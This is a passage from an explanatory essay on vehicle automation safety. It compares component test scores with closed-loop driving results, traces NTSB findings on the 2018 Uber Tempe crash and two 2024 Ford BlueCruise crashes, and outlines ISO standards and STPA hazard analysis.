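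One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Most likely, its landing legs shook as they unfolded, the sensors registered the movement as a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface. The legs unfolded normally, the sensors detected a real movement, and the software followed its requirements, but those requirements didn't account for the effect of unfolding the legs.

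Leveson therefore distinguishes safety from reliability. A reliable part meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. More reliable software would not have saved the lander. A car whose automation often refuses to switch on is unreliable but may still be safe. She treats safety as a control problem, in which designers identify what the system must never do and check that its equipment, operators and managers can prevent it.

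Reliability engineers can reply that they have built safe systems from rated parts for decades. For example, a car has two hydraulic brake circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other working. Engineers measure how often parts fail, work out which combinations of failures are dangerous, and calculate how often those combinations should occur. They do not have to assume that parts fail independently, because they can include the beta factor, which is the 5% in the sensor example.

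The reply holds when parts fail in a few known ways, the measured failure rates come from realistic conditions, and engineers understand how failures depend on one another. The specification must also be right, so that a part that meets it does nothing dangerous. Brake hoses and power supplies come close to meeting these conditions. They wear out in familiar ways, and a leaking hose is a failure in any car on any road.

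Reliability calculations are the right tool for a car's power supply and backup brakes, but they suit learned perception much less well. A missed vehicle may be harmless or fatal depending on its position and on what the planner does, and the miss rate changes with the weather. Nobody can list every kind of scene that will cause a miss. Czarnecki and Salay note that existing standards cover hardware and software that malfunction, whereas their own concern is perception that is not good enough. Leveson's argument is strongest where software interprets the road, or where people and software depend on one another.

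### Planning scores and driving results

Researchers can test directly whether a better component score means better driving. In an open-loop test, they score a model's output on recorded data, and that output doesn't affect what the model receives next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change its next input. Open-loop tests can also penalise a sensible manoeuvre merely because the recorded driver did something else, as Guan and colleagues point out.

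Simple error scores have been poor predictors of how well a model drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that the average squared error in predicting an expert's actions was very weakly correlated with driving quality. They devised better measures, but these were less reliable in harder tests. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 variants of a driving model on longer simulated routes with dense traffic. Two of the 2018 measures had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, where 1 would be perfect. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69.

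Open-loop scores that check for danger can predict closed-loop results better than scores that only measure the distance between planned and recorded paths. NAVSIM, a widely used open-loop benchmark, checks whether a planned path would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or make too little progress. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The two rankings of eight planners had a correlation of 0.90. Among seven planners, the researchers found no significant correlation between path distance and closed-loop results.

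NAVSIM's collision score on its own reached only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for its progress score. The planner with the best collision score came fifth of eight in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious driving. They suggest that a slightly slow planner may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

This is weaker evidence about safety than it appears, because Bench2Drive rewards finishing the route and penalises slow driving, so a planner can lose points without endangering anyone. The eight collision scores also ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5 out of 100, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. Still, in *iPad*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that open-loop collision scores correlated negatively with closed-loop results across 20 versions of each of two planner designs. They suggest this may be because recorded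 traffic cannot react to the car.

Published planners differ in many aspects of design and training, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Zhu and colleagues instead started from one planner and trained it in different ways.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Closed-loop collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
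| Imitating human drivers | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then training on the open-loop score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then training with speed carried over | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The version with the best open-loop score had the most collisions. The closed-loop test had only 90 events of 4 seconds each, so a collision rate of 12.2% means about 11 collisions. The researchers had also chosen half of the events because the published planner failed in them. When they repeated the training on NAVSIM's data, the open-loop score improved and so did the driving, with the collision rate falling from 10.6% to 3.1%. Driving can therefore become either safer or more dangerous as the open-loop score rises.

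Gao and colleagues ran published planners through the same 433 scenes as openpilot. A planner scored zero in a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 metres from its route.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Scenes scored zero, out of 433 | Trained in this simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 217 | No |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 245 | No |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 299 | No |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 63 | Yes |
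| Lao Siji (adapted openpilot) | 88.5 | 35 | Yes |
| openpilot, before adaptation | 82.0 | 247 | No |

DrivoR had the highest NAVSIM score but failed in half of the scenes. The top three planners finished in the same order in both tests, so the NAVSIM score was somewhat informative. But it did not predict how much better the two planners trained in the simulator would do. Those two benefited from knowing the simulator, and Gao and colleagues used these scenes to choose the final version of their own planner. That planner also came third in a competition with a hidden test.

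*DriveE2E* (2025) reports a similar result in a smaller comparison of five models. The model that did best in the open-loop test did not do best in the closed-loop test, but the same model did worst in both. Open-loop tests may therefore be more useful for rejecting a bad planner than for choosing among good ones.

### Seeing a hazard without braking for it

Good perception does not guarantee a safe plan. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited pedestrians and stationary cars into recorded scenes, where the recording car was about to drive. An ordinary object detector found them in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images. The researchers then compared the plans six recent driving models made with and without the object in view.

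For four of the models, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by at most 5.6 percentage points. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 reacted most, but even in its best case, a pedestrian standing 2 seconds ahead, 62% of its plans were unsafe. Excluding unavoidable collisions barely changed the results. Alpamayo 1.5 writes out its reasoning before it plans, and it often described the pedestrian correctly but still planned to drive on.

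Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined the same model in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. In simulated scenes with and without an obstacle, a simple decoder detected the obstacle from the model's internal data with an accuracy of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. The plans depended mainly on the car's recent speed. Removing that speed history changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

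The failure persisted when the model could keep replanning. The researchers placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 reconstructed scenes, and front collisions rose from about one in four runs to four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid the vehicle. When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and steered the planning process away from it, without retraining, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The model had the information and was able to brake, but the connection between the two was too weak, a fault that separate tests of perception and braking would have missed.

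### Detection scores and collisions

Detection scores have a related weakness because they usually count every error equally. In a simulated scene in *EPSM* (2025), the perception system failed to detect the one vehicle on a collision course with the car. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, still ranged from 0.76 to 0.93, but a safety measure that accounted for the approaching vehicle fell from 0.74 to 0.04. The same paper found that ordinary scores and safety agree in most scenarios. As another remedy, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes rating each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a resulting collision.

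Measures that account for the consequences of an error are not necessarily better. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 versions of a detector into the same simulated car and counted collisions. Ordinary average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the collision count. Two planner-aware measures, which compared the planner's path using the detector's output with its path using perfect information, had correlations of only 0.77 and 0.65. Average precision with extra weight for nearby objects had the highest correlation, 0.955.

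These results are the best evidence that component scores can work. The experiment also nearly satisfied the composition rule. Every detector fed the same planner, and the researchers calculated the detection scores from the same drives that produced the collisions, so the test inputs matched the inputs in use. The detectors also varied widely in quality, partly because half of them had only half the training. Under such conditions, a detection score can help a team choose a replacement for one component. The score may not predict collisions if the car uses another planner or drives in weather that the test left out.

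A team can also train a component based on how it affects the whole car. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Fan, Lane and colleagues trained one detector to be accurate and another to reduce how badly a simulated car broke four rules, such as avoiding collisions and not braking unnecessarily. They trained both only in clear weather. In fog, the total violation score was 479 with the accuracy-trained detector and 129 with the rule-trained one.

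In clear weather, the rule-trained detector was right for 84% of the objects that the rules covered, compared with 54% for the other detector. It did worse on the remaining objects, at 58% against 66%. The rules covered only objects in the car's own lane, so they did little to train it to detect vehicles approaching from the side. Training for the whole system, like testing for it, therefore depends on someone having thought of the danger and written it down.

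## Two crash investigations, traced through the whole system

After a serious crash, the NTSB reconstructs the last seconds, names a probable cause and recommends changes, but does not decide legal liability. Its investigations of a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, and of two 2024 crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia are unusually detailed because the cars recorded much of what their components detected and did. In all three crashes, several safeguards worked as designed, but each depended on another to deal with the hazard.

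### Tempe: a delay, a disabled brake and one operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental system, which did all the driving on a mapped route while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. The timeline combines the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

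| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, then at later moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.5 s | It plans a swerve around her, treating her as stationary |
| Milliseconds later | It classifies her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and drops the plan |
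| 1.2 s | It determines that a collision is imminent, at 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The system alerts her that it has begun a controlled slowdown |
| 0.02 s | She starts to steer |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 100 metres away. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. A wrong label would have mattered much less if the prediction component had kept those positions.

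Uber had also built in a one-second delay before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Once braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed to rely on the operator rather than use emergency braking to make it less severe. The car was about 21 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had begun braking then, at 7 metres per second squared after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, it would have hit her at about 19 mph instead of 39, and she would have had slightly longer to get clear.

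The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its system was driving. Uber officials told investigators that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that they could not build their system on top of Volvo's automatic braking, according to Streetsblog USA. Two systems that command the same brakes can conflict, but the NTSB found that Uber had not replaced the full capabilities of the functions it switched off.

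The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, as Fortune (2019) reported. Uber had video of its operators at work but rarely checked it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the car and the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, which were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

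Uber then made Volvo's emergency braking available again, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Fortune reported that Uber also told the NTSB its new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other situations, because Uber already knew which scene it had to handle.

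### San Antonio: a stopped car in plain view

The drivers in the two 2024 crashes were ordinary motorists using a Level 2 feature. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered, according to the NTSB's report HIR-26-02, which covers both crashes.

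The road was straight, dry and lit. A driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda from 1,300 feet (396 metres) away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Another motorist had just changed lanes to avoid it. She estimated that she did this at least 5 seconds before the crash, so her car did not block the Ford driver's view of the Honda right up to the impact.

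The Ford driver had bought his car new and was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The driver monitoring system warned him twice for looking away from the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. At the second warning, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead. He must have looked up, because that ends the warning, but he then looked back at the screen.

The monitor recorded where he looked in the last 5 seconds. The right-hand column applies Ford's rule, which resets the timer after any forward look of at least 0.2 seconds.

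| Seconds before impact | Driver looked at | Duration | Ford's timer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | At least 1.4 s |
| 3.6–3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 s |
| 3.2–1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.6–1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 s |
| 1.2–0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.2–0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 s |

The timer never came close to the 5 seconds needed to trigger a warning. Throughout this period, the monitor classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was also shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for the design of in-car devices, so even a 2-second limit on single glances would not have triggered a warning.

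He watched the road for 1 second out of 5, in three glances. (One passage of the report gives a total of 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists add up to 1.0.) Laboratory work that the NTSB cites suggests he could have learned little from them. People can recognise a hazard in a clip lasting less than half a second when half of the clips contain one, but participants missed 57% of obvious hazards when only 1% of clips did. A nearly empty motorway at night is more like the second case, because a driver there has little reason to expect a stopped car.

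### Would a running total have warned him?

The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This total is the 4 seconds in the table plus the length of one long glance before each warning. Each long glance lasted 5 or 8 seconds, because Ford's first audible warning comes after 8 seconds if the driver is looking at the instrument panel and after 5 seconds if the driver is looking elsewhere off the road.

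The calculation overstates how long the record shows the driver looking away in the 30 seconds before impact. The first warning came 29 seconds before impact, so nearly all of the glance that caused it took place before that period began. The record shows only about 10 to 13 seconds of looking away within the period. The true figure could be higher, since investigators do not know where he was looking for much of the remaining time.

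The running total described earlier, with its limit of 10 seconds in 30 and its 2-second reset, might or might not have triggered a warning, depending on what he did in the periods with no record.

| Did he look ahead for 2 seconds without a break? | Recorded time looking away that counts | Warning from the running total |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Reaches 10 s during the second long glance | At least 8 s before impact |
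| Between the two warnings, but not after the second | 9 to 12 s | None, or less than 3 s before impact |
| After the second warning | 4 s | None |

Ford's rule was plainly too easy to satisfy, but we cannot tell from the record whether a running total would have prevented the crash. Even if the driver never looked ahead for 2 seconds at a stretch, the extra warning might have come at the same moment as one he received.

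His response to the real warnings points to a different remedy. Ford's warnings grew stronger only while the driver kept looking away. If he glanced up, the sequence restarted, however recently the car had last warned him. A system that kept a record of the first warning could have made the second one stronger, for example by adding vibration and slowing the car.

### How the car treated the Honda

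In the San Antonio crash, emergency braking was on but never requested braking. The 65 mph cut-off described earlier would have kept cruise control from slowing the car even if the sensors had detected the Honda. The module that should have stored the sensors' results saved nothing from this crash, so nobody knows whether the radar or the camera detected the Honda.

Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of combined radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. At 75 mph at night, therefore, cruise control did not respond to stopped vehicles, and emergency braking could not be relied on to do so. That left braking to the driver, whom the monitor had classified as attentive.

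### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another 2022 Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Roadworks had reduced the speed limit from 55 to 45 mph (72 km/h), and the car was doing 72 mph (116 km/h). A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius, one of whom was standing on the road.

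The NTSB estimates that the Ford's 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. Cannabis may have made her impairment worse. She had switched to hands-free mode only 86 seconds before the crash. In the vigilance experiments described earlier, attention faded over tens of minutes, but this driver was inattentive almost from the start.

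The car warned the driver to look at the road 26 seconds before impact, and 3 seconds later the monitor recorded that she was looking at it. For the last 5 seconds, it classified her gaze as forward with high confidence. But a still image from 2 seconds before impact shows her forearms on the wheel and a dark rectangular object in her left hand, near the top of the wheel.

Investigators tested whether holding a phone in that position could make the monitor record the driver's gaze incorrectly. The camera is on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it cannot capture something held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The investigators put a volunteer in an identical parked car and asked him to look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. Both times the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the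 wheel without the phone, the system correctly recorded that he was looking inside the car.

The test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering a warning, but it does not prove that she did. The volunteer was 3 inches taller than her, the object in the image is not clearly identifiable, and investigators never obtained her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, but they would not show use of most other apps. The NTSB calls phone use likely, which is a fair reading of the image and her complete lack of response.

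A better camera position would still have left her drunkenness undetected, since Ford designed the monitor to detect distraction but not drowsiness or impairment.

### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

This time the module stored the combined results from the radar and camera. It gives each detected vehicle a confidence score from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5.

| Time before impact | Recorded result | Probable explanation |
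|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead, about 5 m to the right | A Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle | The Elantra is ahead, but the system does not report it |
| 0.4 s | Stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 | The Elantra |
| 0.2 s | Stationary vehicle 8 m ahead, confidence 0 | The Elantra |
| 0.2 to 0 s | Request for a collision warning, but none for braking | Warnings need less certainty than braking |

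Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was about 64 metres away, closer than the Genesis the system was reporting. The module records only one lead vehicle at a time, so its data don't show whether the software was also tracking the Elantra. The camera never identified a threat, and the NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from radar alone.

A lower confidence threshold would have made little difference, because full braking for the last 0.4 seconds would have slowed the car by only about 9 mph. The more important failure was that the system reported no stationary vehicle until the Ford was 15 metres away.

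The Genesis should have alerted an attentive driver, but it may also have hidden the Elantra. The module stored only 2 seconds of data before the crash, so investigators could not tell when the Genesis changed lanes or how long the Ford's driver had a clear view.

This table compares the safeguards in the two crashes.

| Safeguard | San Antonio | Philadelphia | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
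| Cruise control | Held about 75 mph | Held about 71 mph | Emergency braking or the driver to deal with stopped vehicles |
| Emergency braking | On; no request to brake | On; no request to brake | The driver to respond to anything it could not confirm |
| Collision warning | No record | Requested in the last 0.2 s | A driver with time to react |
| Driver monitoring | Driver classified as attentive | Driver classified as attentive | Forward gaze meaning attention to the road |
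| Driver | Mostly looking at the screen | Drunk, and probably looking at a phone | The car, to an unsafe degree |

Each row depends on another, and none contains a safeguard that could handle a stopped car at that speed on its own. An attentive driver could have handled it, but the monitor's tests were too weak to ensure that the driver was paying attention.

### Cruising faster than the tests

The Mach-E could drive itself much faster than anyone had tested its emergency braking against a stopped vehicle. The test speeds below applied when Ford built the two cars.

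| Speed | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | Fastest emergency-braking test towards a stopped car by the US government and the IIHS |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | Speed limit at the Philadelphia crash site |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | Fastest such test by Euro NCAP |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | Above this, cruise control does not slow for vehicles that have never registered as moving |
| 72 and 75 mph (116 and 120 km/h) | Impact speeds in Philadelphia and San Antonio |
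| 80 mph (129 km/h) | Maximum in hands-free BlueCruise |
| 113 mph (182 km/h) | Maximum in hands-on BlueCruise |

The Mach-E did well in all of these tests, but they provided little evidence about its performance at motorway speeds. A car at 75 mph needs nine times the braking distance of a car at 25 mph, so its sensors have to recognise a stopped vehicle from much further away. According to the owner's manual, emergency braking worked up to the car's maximum speed, though darkness and other conditions could reduce its performance. The manual did not mention that cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

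Test speeds have since increased. The IIHS now tests emergency braking at up to 43 mph, and Euro NCAP tests how cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at approach speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

BlueCruise can also run without Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, Ford's function for adjusting the car's speed to the posted limit. Even when the function is on, the driver can set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. The car in Philadelphia was traveling at 71 to 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, where the function would have allowed at most 65 mph, so the NTSB concluded that it was off.

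This is probably right, but it depends on the camera having read the roadworks signs. The car's map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. The camera's reading takes priority and the signs were clearly visible, but the car did not record which limit it was using.

Speed mattered a great deal in Philadelphia. The shape of the road gave drivers a line of sight to the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away when no other vehicle was in the way. Covering that distance takes 5 seconds at the Ford's speed of about 72 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 152 metres to stop from 72 mph, almost the entire sight distance, but only 71 metres from 45 mph.

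### What the new braking standard would require

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), the first US rule to require emergency braking on all new cars and other light vehicles. Most must comply by 1 September 2029, according to the NTSB's report. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Emergency braking must also activate between 62 and 90 mph (145 km/h), but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction in that range. The requirements also apply in the dark with dipped headlights. The car must avoid hitting pedestrians at up to about 45 mph.

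To estimate what this could mean in a crash like the one in San Antonio, the NTSB assumed that the car brakes at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) and that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force. From 62 mph (27.7 metres per second), the car travels 5.5 metres before the brakes reach full force and another 39.2 metres (27.7² / (2 × 9.8)) under full braking. The total is about 44.7 metres, which matches the NTSB's figure of 146 feet.

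Now suppose the car is doing 74 mph, or 33.1 metres per second, and starts to brake at the same distance. It travels 6.6 metres while the braking force builds up, which leaves 38.1 metres. Its speed at impact is √(33.1² − 2 × 9.8 × 38.1), or about 18.6 metres per second. That is 42 mph, slightly more than the NTSB's figure of about 39. Either speed is far less dangerous than 74 mph. In a study that the NTSB cites, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

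However, the standard does not require a car at 74 mph to start braking 44.7 metres away. If it started braking at 30 metres, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 56 mph. If it started at 15 metres, the distance at which the Ford in Philadelphia detected the Elantra, it would hit at about 68 mph. All three cars would have activated their brakes before impact. The NTSB acknowledges that the benefit above 62 mph is speculative.

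At 45 mph, the same standard would require the car to avoid the Elantra completely, which the NTSB says would have prevented both deaths in Philadelphia. That assumes the car would perform as well on a curve, behind a swerving vehicle, as it does in the test. If the car had still detected the Elantra only 15 metres away, it would have hit the Elantra at about 31 mph. But at a lower speed, the sensors have more time to increase the confidence of a detection at each distance, so driving slower would have improved the odds even with the 2022 equipment.

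### Ford's explanation

Ford defended its settings to investigators as a balance between missed hazards and false alarms. It said that the risk of choosing the wrong target grows with distance, and that its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

The danger of false braking can justify a high threshold for emergency braking, but not hands-free cruising at 80 mph on the assumption that a driver with little to do will spot every stopped vehicle. If the sensors cannot confirm a stopped car in time to brake at that speed, Ford could have set a lower maximum speed or required stronger evidence that the driver was paying attention.

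The NTSB praised Ford for limiting hands-free driving to mapped motorways and for monitoring the driver's gaze, whereas some earlier systems had measured only force on the steering wheel. The IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. Since Ford was not especially careless, other manufacturers may have similar gaps between their components.

### The drivers' part

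The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction caused by relying too much on the automation. The driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", but this does not fit the record of his gaze. He accepted that he might have glanced at the navigation screen.

The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash also included alcohol. Safeguards that relied on this driver's judgement were unlikely to work well, because she had chosen to drive drunk and at 27 mph over the limit, although she told police she had been doing no more than 64 mph. Without BlueCruise, she might have watched the road more, or drifted out of her lane and crashed sooner.

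The Honda driver also contributed to the danger by stopping on a motorway. His blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the Texas limit. That may explain why he stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

Even if the drivers were at fault, that doesn't show the design was adequate, because manufacturers can expect some customers to be distracted or drunk. The NTSB found that the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash, and that Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise contributed to the one in Philadelphia. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026), Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane centering because "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted."

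### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB cannot order anyone to change a design, but it made six new recommendations. Two were to Ford and applied only to new vehicles:

- Driver monitoring should meet the requirements that the NTSB wants for all new Level 2 cars, including the detection of repeated short glances and of phones in the line of sight.
- BlueCruise should run only with emergency braking on, and should limit speeding in a way that reflects the system's abilities and the complexity of the road.

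These changes would have had different effects in the two crashes. Keeping the car to the speed limit would have slowed it by 27 mph in Philadelphia but by less than 5 mph in San Antonio. Detecting the phone could have produced a warning in Philadelphia, though a drunk driver might not have responded well to it. Requiring emergency braking to be on would have changed nothing in either crash, because neither driver had switched it off, but it is still a sensible precaution for other drivers.

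The NTSB also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. Such limits would address the mismatch in both crashes more directly than a better camera. A manufacturer would have to show that emergency braking, cruise control and driver monitoring could together handle a stopped car at the highest speed it allowed.

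Its three new recommendations to NHTSA covered driver monitoring, crash notification and data recording. When it published the report, it listed the one on driver monitoring as awaiting a response.

The NTSB also repeated an earlier request that all new vehicles be able to detect a driver impaired by alcohol and limit or prevent driving. Congress had ordered a rule on such technology by November 2024. NHTSA missed that deadline. It planned to finish analysing public comments by November 2026 but had no date for a proposed rule.

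## Setting requirements for each component and planning for its failure

At 75 mph, the 2022 Mach-E relied on its driver to brake for a stopped vehicle. A design team can find such a gap before a crash by starting from the hazard, working out what has to happen to prevent it, and assigning each task to a component that can do it. The team also has to decide what the car does when a component fails.

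### Faults, limits and unsafe commands

The car industry's main standard for electronic faults is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, whether the malfunction comes from a random hardware failure or a mistake in development. Its part on early design, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), has a team list hazardous events and give each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

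The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. For a life-threatening fault in an everyday situation, the level is B if almost any driver could easily cope and D if many could not. A team that assumes the driver is paying attention, when the driver may be reading, will therefore set the level too low.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses how well a system performs when nothing is broken, which Part 3 of ISO 26262 does not. It covers functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in a specification or technical limits such as a sensor's range. An insufficiency does no harm until it is activated by a "triggering condition," such as a road sign that the emergency braking system misidentifies as a vehicle.

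ISO (2022) gives the example of a Level 2 motorway system with a camera that monitors the driver. Someone gets hurt only if one condition makes the car drive wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and another condition stops the camera from detecting the inattention. The San Antonio crash had all three: a stopped car at night, a driver reading a navigation screen, and short glances that kept resetting the timer. The standard also covers mode confusion and foreseeable misuse, such as falling asleep at Level 2.

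ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both standards to components that use AI, mainly machine learning. It gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for a learned component, managing its data, testing it and monitoring it after release, but leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. It sets no detailed product requirements because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Manufacturers therefore have to build a safety argument for each project and cannot rely on meeting a set accuracy figure.

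System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from Leveson's view of safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands from people or machines that would be unsafe, then for reasons those commands might be given. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes STPA can reveal. STPA can be used alongside the standards, and an annex to ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example.

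| Method | Question about a crash like San Antonio | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Could a fault disable emergency braking? | Weak performance without a fault |
| ISO 21448 | Can the radar and camera confirm a stopped car at 75 mph in the dark? | Faults and cyberattacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Did the detector's training and test data include enough stopped cars at night? | Finding the vehicle's hazards |
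| STPA | Why might cruise control hold its speed towards a stopped car while the driver looks at a screen? | How likely each scenario is |

ISO plans to revise all three of its documents. The new edition of ISO 26262's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was still a working draft in March 2026. In its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), the consultancy Omnex expects the third edition of ISO 26262 in the second quarter of 2028, so teams designing cars today have to use the 2018 edition.

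### A takeover request that comes too late

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real projects. The analysis below applies it to the Level 3 car from the motorway example, which drives at 90 km/h and should give its driver 10 seconds' notice. The car and all the figures are invented.

The analysis starts with the loss to prevent, here death or injury, and the hazard that could lead to it, here the car reaching a situation it cannot handle before anyone has taken control. The system includes the car and its standby driver but not the road, the weather or other traffic.

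The team then draws a diagram of who controls what. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a controller as having a model of the thing it controls, updating that model from feedback, and using it to choose commands. The component that checks the operational design domain is a controller. Its command is the takeover request, and its feedback comes from perception and the cabin camera. The driver is also a controller, commanding the car through the wheel and pedals and getting feedback from the road, the display and the alert.

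Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways in which a command can be hazardous. The table applies them to both controllers.

| Type of unsafe command | The car's takeover request | The driver's steering |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The lane lines end and no request comes | The driver sleeps through the request |
| Given when unsafe | The request comes during an emergency swerve | The driver jerks the wheel towards a lorry |
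| Too early or too late | The request comes 4 seconds before the limit | The first steering input comes after the limit |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The alert stops when the driver touches the wheel while still looking at a phone | The driver brakes, then lets go, expecting the car to steer |

For the late request, the last step is to ask how it could happen. Each answer leads to a requirement for a particular component.

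| Why the request could be late | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Perception averages its confidence in the lane lines over several seconds, so the value falls slowly | Perception reports the loss of the lines within 0.3 seconds |
| The domain checker waits for the lines to return, as they did after an earlier gap | The checker sends the request while the car can still drive for 10 seconds without lines |
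| The map still shows lines that a road crew has removed | The camera overrides the map on whether lines exist |
| The alert waits behind a navigation message in the display computer | The request goes ahead of every other message and sounds within 0.2 seconds |
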